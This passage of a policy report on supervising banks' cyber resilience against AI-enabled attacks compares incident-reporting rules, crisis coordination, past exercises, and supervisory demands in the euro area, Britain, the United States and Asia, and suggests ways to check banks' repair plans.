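| 6 | Thursday 12:00 | The first DORA report is due | The bank's supervisor, which informs the European authorities |
| 8 | Thursday 14:00 | A New York bank determines that the attack has seriously disrupted its payments | Its main federal regulator, within 36 hours |
| 44 | Saturday 02:00 | The New York bank's report is due | The same regulator |

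Under DORA, a bank must send the first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A second report is due 72 hours after the first, and banks get no extra time for weekends. The final report is due within a month of the second.

The American 36-hour deadline runs from when the bank determines that an incident is serious enough to report. If the New York bank took ten hours longer to decide, its deadline would move from Friday evening to Saturday morning, New York time. The same rule requires a supplier to tell its bank customers as soon as possible about an incident that has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, their services for four hours or more.

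These reports show supervisors how many banks have the same problem, so that the central bank can judge whether it needs to lend. They would arrive too late to stop the attack from spreading. According to CrowdStrike, attackers take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they compromise to another, and the first DORA report is due after six hours.

The other 59 banks need a faster warning. As soon as the Frankfurt bank has cut its connection, it can send an alert through FS-ISAC that names the faulty feature, explains how to switch it off and lists the addresses the false orders came from. The bank can leave out its own name. If the alert goes out at 07:00 instead of when the supplier confirms the flaw at 09:00, each of the other banks has two more hours to protect itself.

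That early alert may be wrong. If the Frankfurt bank blames the gateway when the intruder used a stolen password, 59 banks might switch off a service that was never compromised. The Frankfurt bank should say how sure it is and suggest a step that is easy to reverse, such as holding payments to new recipients for two hours.

A bank that operates in several countries has to describe the same attack to several authorities, each with its own form. The people best able to describe the attack are also trying to stop it. The Financial Stability Board published a common reporting format, FIRE, in 2025, but each authority decides whether to use it. Until more authorities adopt it, a bank can keep one continuously updated record of the facts and have someone outside the technical team fill in the forms.

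### Who may disconnect a firm

Each bank can cut its own connection to the gateway, and the supplier can switch the gateway off for everyone. The central banks that run T2 can also suspend a member that endangers the system. As a last resort, European supervisors can make banks stop using a technology company that the EU has designated as critical, but the company first gets time to respond to recommendations, so this power is of little use in the first 48 hours.

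In practice, the banks and the supplier will have made the main decisions by Thursday afternoon. A bank that decides alone may protect itself but harm others. If 20 of the 60 banks disconnect without warning and each normally sends €100 million a day, by evening the other banks could be missing €2 billion in expected payments. They may then hold back their own payments because they don't know why the money hasn't come.

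A joint call at 10:00 would reduce this danger. The supplier could say which versions were affected, each bank could say whether it was disconnecting, and the central bank could say when it would lend. Each bank could still choose its own response. A bank with a second gateway could disconnect at once, while a bank without one might limit the size of payments until it had sent its most urgent ones.

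Reconnecting is harder to coordinate because no bank wants to go first. The supplier may have a patch by Friday noon, but 60 separate inspections could take days. One independent test of the patched gateway could serve all the banks.

### Who organises the response, and who speaks to the public

In Britain, firms and authorities develop response plans and guidance in advance through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. During an attack, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority coordinate their decisions and public statements under a separate agreement, the Authorities' Response Framework.

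The European Union has more authorities to coordinate. In 2024 its three financial supervisory authorities announced a systemic cyber incident coordination framework (EU-SCICF) to connect them with the ECB, the ESRB and national authorities when an attack could threaten financial stability. It helps them share information and agree on a response, but each keeps its own powers. In the gateway attack, the framework would be most useful if banks in several countries had disconnected and no single national authority could see the whole problem.

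In the United States, federal and state financial regulators coordinate through the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee, which the Treasury leads. Firms coordinate through the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, and the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) sends the technical warnings. Having separate groups lets regulators discuss a weak bank in private, but regulators and firms need a quick way to share what they know.

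The G7 Cyber Expert Group brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the G7 countries, but it can't order any of them to act. In the example, it would mainly save the authorities in Frankfurt, London and New York from having to find one another's duty officers on Thursday morning. Singapore is not in the G7, so its authorities would have to rely on direct contacts or FS-ISAC.

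The groups that Asian authorities turned to in 2026 have different purposes. Japan's working group grew out of the finance minister's April meeting with the heads of the central bank and the largest banks. People at that level can commit their own institutions in a crisis, but they need technical staff to tell them what has happened. Hong Kong's industry group is helping to design the city's new stress test, and a group that designs tests may not be able to lead the response to a real attack. Singapore's one-hour reporting rule gives its authority very early notice, but the reports contain little more than the fact that something is wrong.

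No single organisation can speak for everyone during an attack, because the supplier knows most about the flaw, each bank has to tell its customers whether their payments have gone out, and the central bank is the most credible source on whether the system as a whole is safe. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires a bank to inform clients without undue delay when a major incident affects their financial interests. If the supplier announces at 11:00 that the problem is solved and a bank announces at 11:15 that its payments are still down, customers may trust neither.

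Firms and authorities responding to an attack should agree on a few facts before making any public statement, such as which service has stopped, whether balances are correct and when the next announcement will come. They should publish these facts on websites that customers already know, because an attacker can use AI to forge an announcement within minutes. If nobody yet knows whether balances are correct, they should say so, because a false reassurance would make later statements much harder to believe.

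### What sector-wide exercises have found

Authorities have rehearsed their response to cyber attacks on banks for more than a decade. In Britain's Waking Shark II exercise, in November 2013, banks, market infrastructures and authorities responded to a simulated three-day attack by a hostile state. The organisers recommended that a single industry body coordinate communications during an incident. They also reminded firms to report attacks to the police, which some had neglected to do in the exercise.

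The European Central Bank's UNITAS exercise in June 2018 simulated an attack that had corrupted data at market infrastructures, so participants had to discuss how to restore records that depended on one another. In 2020 a board of European infrastructures, which the ECB chairs, launched a scheme for its members to share information about threats.

The Hamilton exercises, held in the United States in the mid-2010s, are the clearest case of exercises changing what banks do. They led the industry to create Sheltered Harbor. Participating banks store a protected copy of customers' account data every day in a standard format, so that customers could still access their money if their bank's own systems and backups failed.

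The G7's three-day exercise in June 2019 resembled the attack on the gateway more closely. It simulated malicious software in a technical component that many financial firms used, and 24 authorities took part. In April 2024, the G7 Cyber Expert Group ran another exercise, which simulated a large attack on infrastructures and firms in all seven countries. The public announcements described the scenarios but not how well the authorities did, so other countries could learn little from them.

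All these exercises took place before frontier models could find and exploit flaws at scale. Their dates were also announced in advance, so the right people were available. An attack that starts in several countries on a Sunday night would be a harder test, and an organiser can test parts of it with little effort. For example, the supplier of the gateway could call all 60 banks' emergency numbers without warning at 03:00. If each bank has a 90% chance of answering within 15 minutes, about six would not hear of the flaw in time.

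The organisers can also ask each bank which outside investigators it would call. If too many banks name the same firm, some could hire a second firm before a real attack, or they could all agree which banks get help first.

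## What financial supervisors demand of banks, by country

Banks take part in most warning groups and exercises voluntarily, but supervisors can order a bank to act. After April, many supervisors wrote to the banks they oversee. In *When machines attack*, the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors, compared the responses of authorities in eleven jurisdictions. Most were telling banks to carry out their existing duties faster, especially patching and recovery, rather than writing new cyber rules for AI.

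Some of these authorities press banks much harder than others. The table compares two in Europe and two in the United States.

| | Euro area | United Kingdom | US federal regulators | New York State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main step in 2026 | Letter to the heads of the largest banks | Joint statement by the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority | Speeches and testimony by the Federal Reserve | Guidance for times of heightened threat |
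| Binding rules behind it | DORA | Operational resilience rules | General safety rules and the 36-hour reporting rule | The state's cybersecurity regulation |
| Deadline | 31 October 2026 | None | None | None for the guidance, 15 April each year for a certificate |
| What banks hand in | An action plan | Nothing new | Nothing new | The yearly certificate, which is older than the guidance |
| Follow-up | Supervisors check each bank's progress and compare all the plans | A published review of firms | Regular contact with banks | Ordinary examinations |

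### The euro area's action plans

The ECB directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. On 7 July the chair of its Supervisory Board, Claudia Buch, wrote to all their chief executives. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October. The plan must set out concrete measures, the resources for them, who is responsible and when each measure will be finished.

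In the short term, banks should reduce and monitor everything outsiders can reach from the internet, apply more patches faster, and improve detection. They should check whether their suppliers are ready for more frequent patches and write the necessary speed into their contracts. Longer-term measures include replacing old systems, dividing networks into smaller segments, and rehearsing recovery from harder attacks, such as a zero-day used against many systems at once. Buch also wants banks to promptly resolve open findings from earlier inspections and the 2024 cyber stress test.

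The letter sets no deadline for critical patches, so a bank that promises to patch within two days and one that promises to do so within 20 could both comply. Most of the specific actions it lists are only for banks to consider. The law firm A&O Shearman still describes the letter as a "material escalation of supervisory expectations" in *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026). That description is fair because the letter is based on DORA, which is binding, and supervisors can hold each bank to the written promises in its plan.

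The ECB will compare the banks' plans and tell the banks what it learns. It was still assessing the plans on 9 November, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro area finance ministers.

### What the ECB found at the banks

The ECB also reviews each bank every year. *Sicurezza informatica banche* (2026), an Italian news report on this year's results, says that 92% of 108 banks (about 99) had shortcomings in digital security, in their dealings with outside suppliers or in their controls on computer systems. One gap in any area was enough to count, and an incomplete supplier contract is less dangerous than an unpatched firewall, so the figure doesn't show that 99 banks are easy to break into.

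*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of the banks received poor supervisory scores. This is more worrying than the 92%, because a score should reflect how serious the weaknesses are. Neither figure is evidence about the action plans, which banks had submitted less than three weeks before the results came out.

The ECB (2026) kept capital requirements broadly stable for 2027. More capital would help a bank absorb the loss from a theft, but it wouldn't fix the bank's systems. The ECB has more direct ways to force repairs. The ECB (2025) described legally binding measures against severe weaknesses that inspectors had found, and said it was ready to enforce repairs that banks had put off for too long. In 2022 it fined the Spanish bank Abanca about €3.1 million for deliberately missing the deadline to report a cyber incident. In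 its *Priorities & risks* for 2027–29, the ECB promises more pressure on banks with serious unresolved shortcomings.

Some evidence suggests that such pressure works. An ECB paper on the 2024 cyber stress test, as summarised by the consultancy iason, compares changes in spending at banks that were more and less affected by the test. Announcing the test raised banks' average spending on cybersecurity by about 45%, and banks that had lagged behind increased theirs by about 80% relative to their peers. Banks that supervisors had inspected or given detailed findings responded most strongly. Banks also replaced old systems and kept more of their specialists. Higher spending doesn't prove that a bank is harder to attack, and the ECB was studying the effect of its own test. But the results suggest that supervisors' letters will achieve more when backed by inspections.

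### The European warning and Germany's short inspections

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published a formal warning about frontier AI on the same day as Buch's letter. Under EU law, recipients of a warning do not have to act on it or explain why not, as they would with an ESRB recommendation. The ESRB called for a coordinated response that includes AI companies, software makers and open-source maintainers, which bank supervisors do not control. It will reassess the danger every quarter and consider further steps.

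Germany's supervisor, BaFin, has set up a division for "IT spotlight" inspections, which take far less time than full ones. If a full inspection took eight people 12 weeks and a short one took three people two weeks, BaFin could carry out 16 short inspections with the staff time needed for one full inspection. Three inspectors could check in two weeks whether a bank had installed October's PHP patches, but they would be much less likely to discover that nobody can restore its ledger from a backup.

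Short inspections suit smaller banks especially well. Small banks are the main victims in the ESRB's scenario of widespread theft, and Buch's letter went only to the largest banks. National authorities such as BaFin directly supervise most of the others, and DORA applies to both groups.

### Britain's statement and review

The joint statement of 15 May by the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury covers many of the same topics as Buch's letter, from boards' understanding of AI to recovery. It adds that firms should consider whether they have suitable insurance. But it sets no deadline, and a footnote says it is not meant to introduce new expectations. In *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Baker McKenzie nevertheless reads it as a clear signal of how the regulator will apply existing rules.

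Since March 2025, those rules have required British firms to be able to keep their important services within their impact tolerances during a severe but plausible disruption. A bank that ignored the statement could break this requirement if its payments then stopped for too long. At large firms, a named senior manager is also normally responsible for technology and can face personal penalties for failing to take reasonable steps.

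The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group issued more practical, voluntary guidance in June. The group expects the time for repairing flaws to fall from weeks to days, and sometimes to hours.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, then asked firms how they were preparing. The FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience* (September 2026) reports that firms using the models find flaws faster than they can repair them. Even after specialists discard many of the reported flaws, the rest strain the teams that fix, test and approve changes. Some firms started with small trials to learn which steps cause delays. Several had stopped ranking flaws by severity score alone, since minor flaws can together pose a serious risk.

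The review includes no numbers, and the firms that struggled most had little reason to volunteer details. It is useful mainly because many of the difficulties it describes are in the firms' own procedures, which a supervisor can examine.

### The lighter American course

Federal regulators in the United States have publicly asked less of banks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that supervisors should follow developments, keep in regular contact with banks of all sizes and review their own approach based on what the industry tells them. In June she told Congress that frontier models had dramatically sped up the discovery of flaws, including in banking, and that banks should stay free to adopt AI in ways that suit their business. The government has also offered some banks its own security tools and set up Gold Eagle to coordinate repairs.

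A small bank with three technology staff saves weeks of work if it doesn't have to write a plan. But without plans in a common form, the Federal Reserve can't easily see how many banks lack the staff to patch faster. The public record may understate the pressure on American banks, because examiners work with the largest ones all year and the law keeps most of what examiners demand confidential.

New York's Department of Financial Services goes further, with guidance on extra measures for a "heightened cyber security threat environment", a term it says can cover the release of a new frontier model. The measures include reducing what attackers can reach, detecting them and recovering from attacks. The state's binding cybersecurity regulation already requires firms to fix flaws promptly, in order of risk. Every April, the chief executive and the head of security must also certify that the firm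 complies or acknowledge in writing that it does not.

A signature makes it harder for a chief executive to claim later that they were never told about the problem. However, the regulation applies only to firms that the state licenses. JPMorgan Chase's main bank, for example, has a national charter and so answers to federal regulators instead.

### Asia, Australia, Canada and South Africa

Australia's regulators have published more than most. The prudential regulator, APRA, wrote to financial firms on 30 April that models such as Mythos would make attacks more likely, faster and larger. The markets regulator, ASIC, followed on 8 May with an open letter about neglected security basics, and in August the two published a checklist for boards. An older rule, which may matter more than any of these, requires a firm to tell APRA within ten business days about a serious security weakness that it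 doesn't expect to fix in time. Few countries have such a direct requirement. A bank that searches all its code with a strong model may have many more such weaknesses to report.

Singapore's central bank has formed a taskforce with the city's banks to write guidance on AI-driven attacks. The central bank's binding rules were already among the strictest. A bank must report a serious incident within an hour and limit unplanned downtime for each critical system to four hours in any 12 months.

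In June, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks in a circular to review their defences on the assumption that attackers work at machine speed. Japan's Financial Services Agency and central bank have jointly and formally asked firms to take short-term measures. Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, has published two bulletins, one on frontier AI and one on AI agents. It expects boards to receive timely, actionable information on how faster attacks could affect their bank. South Africa's central bank has written to the industry about continuous monitoring and the duties of boards. A 2016 rule requires India's banks to report unusual cyber incidents to the Reserve Bank of India within two to six hours.

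### Whether the old rules are enough

New rules are slow to take effect. The European Commission proposed DORA in September 2020, and it didn't apply until January 2025. On the same timetable, a law proposed today would apply from the spring of 2031, and nobody knows what models will be able to do by then. Existing duties don't mention any particular technology, so they apply to an attack by an AI agent as much as to one by a person. The Financial Stability Institute therefore advises authorities to build on existing standards and apply them with more urgency.

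The ECB found that most banks have not yet fully met existing demands, which supports this view. A fixed legal deadline for patching could also do harm, because a public website needs patches sooner than a ledger does.

The old rules are weakest where they set time intervals chosen when threats changed more slowly. DORA requires selected firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, so a bank that finished a test in March 2026 might not face another until 2029. Less than eight months after Mythos Preview was announced, AISI reported that two models had taken over its hardened network. Supervisors can correct this without a new law, because DORA lets them ask a firm to test more often.

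Older rules still need some additions. *When machines attack* calls for specific controls on banks' own AI agents, which those rules rarely spell out.

Relying on old rules also leaves banks unsure what they must do. After an attack, a British supervisor could ask why a bank had ignored the joint statement. Cautious banks will therefore treat the statement as a rule, while careless ones will point to the footnote. Authorities could reduce the uncertainty by giving a few worked examples of what they would consider too slow.

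### Approvals and reports during a surge of patches

Banks complain that supervisors want faster patching but also a record of every change. Suppose documenting and approving a patch takes three hours of staff time. Two patches a day would take six hours, but six a day would take 18, which is more than two people's full-time work. If the bank approves a standard procedure for common patches in advance and automates the record-keeping, the time might fall to one hour per patch, so six patches would take the same six hours that two did before.

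DORA's detailed rules let banks finish assessing and approving an emergency change after making it, so part of the delay comes from banks' own procedures. In her letter, Buch asks banks to adapt those procedures to allow quick urgent repairs without destabilising their systems.

The complaint about reports is stronger, because the people who write them often also repair the systems. If each of the 108 banks in the ECB's review spent ten weeks of specialists' time on its action plan, the plans together would have taken more than 20 years of work. The ECB has acknowledged the burden and postponed its yearly questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. It will also consider case by case whether to delay inspections or less urgent repairs.

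Rules on downtime can also discourage banks from patching. The Institute of International Finance, which represents large financial firms, argues that supervisors should treat planned downtime for patching as responsible practice, not as a failure. Singapore's four-hour limit already counts only unplanned downtime. A bank that closes a service for an hour to patch it uses none of the allowance, but an hour's outage after a bad patch uses a quarter of it. The limit gives banks a reason to test patches and warn customers, though it might also lead a nervous manager to delay a patch too long.

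### Whether supervisors have the skills

A supervisor who can't judge a bank's code or network has to rely on the bank's own description of them. Suppose a specialist needs a week to examine one action plan properly. Ten specialists would need almost 11 weeks to examine 108 plans. They would finish in mid-January and still not have checked whether any of the plans works. The same few specialists also have to inspect banks and respond to incidents.

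Authorities are hiring and training staff. PwC's *The EBA publishes follow-up Report on ICT risk assessment* (2026) summarises a review by the European Banking Authority. The review found that EU supervisors were building up their expertise in technology and making more use of comparisons across banks. This is encouraging, but it is one authority's assessment of its partners. The Financial Stability Institute still lists investing in supervisors' expertise among the tasks ahead.

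By contrast, Bowman announced in October 2025 that the Federal Reserve Board would cut its supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026. The cuts won't necessarily fall on technology specialists, but they will make it harder to hire more.

Supervisors can't match the salaries that banks and AI companies pay, so they need to use their scarce experts well. One team could examine a product that 50 banks use, instead of 50 teams each asking about it. Supervisors could also use an AI model to find missing dates and inconsistent numbers in banks' plans. Because these plans describe the banks' weaknesses in detail, the model should run on the supervisor's own servers.

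### Whether the big technology suppliers escape

Buch reminds banks that they remain "fully accountable" for risks from technology they outsource. Banks object that they can't inspect a cloud company the size of Amazon or Microsoft, let alone make it repair a flaw. Fining the bank punishes a customer for its supplier's mistake. But excusing banks from this responsibility would be worse, because they would have little reason to choose suppliers carefully or prepare for a supplier's failure.

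Supervisors have some power over banks' large suppliers. In November 2025 the European authorities named the first 19 technology companies they would oversee under DORA, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The authorities can inspect these companies and fine those that refuse to cooperate, but they can only recommend repairs. British regulators can set rules for suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical. American regulators have been able to examine banks' service companies since 1962.

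Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the European list. That made sense while banks used their models mainly for experiments. If many banks come to depend on the same developer to sort security alarms, the authorities will have as much reason to oversee that developer as they have to oversee a cloud company.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires software makers to report security flaws that attackers are using. From September 2026, they must do so within 24 hours of learning of such a flaw. This gives authorities earlier warning, but banks still have to wait for the patch. Supervisors can demand information from the largest suppliers, but they have much more power over the banks that depend on those suppliers.

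### Telling a working plan from a paper one

A bank can write a persuasive plan without changing anything. A supervisor can check whether the bank has acted on its plan by asking for evidence that would be hard to produce if it had not.

| Claim in the plan | How the supervisor can check it |
|---|---|
| The inventory is complete | Scan the bank's public addresses, pick 20 machines and ask who is responsible for each |
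| The bank patches critical flaws quickly | Ask when it learned of October's PHP flaws, when it shielded its first server and when it confirmed the last repair |
| Suppliers are prepared | Read three suppliers' written answers and the repair deadlines in their contracts |
| Managers can act at any hour | Call the person with authority to disconnect the bank at 03:00 on a Sunday |

The ECB asked banks to state their resources, so its staff can tell without an on-site visit when a plan promises more work than the assigned staff can do. Suppose a bank promises to repair 90 critical flaws a month, and each takes 12 hours to fix, test and install. That is 1,080 hours of work. If the plan assigns four engineers who can each spend 150 hours a month on it, the bank has only 600 hours and needs at least four more engineers.

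A supervisor can also check a bank's figures by inspecting a random sample of machines instead of every one. Suppose a bank reports that it protected 95% of its important servers within two days of the PHP release. An inspector picks 20 at random and finds that five of them took longer. If the bank's figure were right, a result that bad would occur only about once in 400 samples. The inspector should then ask how the bank arrived at 95%.

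The FCA suggests that firms ask themselves where repairs are likely to get stuck. This is a good question for supervisors to ask too, because a bank that expects no difficulties has probably not tried to patch faster. A bank that has tried will know the answer, for example that two people approve all changes to the ledger and one of them is on leave.

Banks will hide weaknesses if admitting them leads straight to a penalty. A supervisor could give a bank reasonable time to fix the weaknesses it reports itself, and be stricter about those that inspectors find. The bank should also have to keep its original deadlines in later versions of its repair plan. Otherwise it could move a repair from March to June and then to September, and each version would show the work as on schedule.
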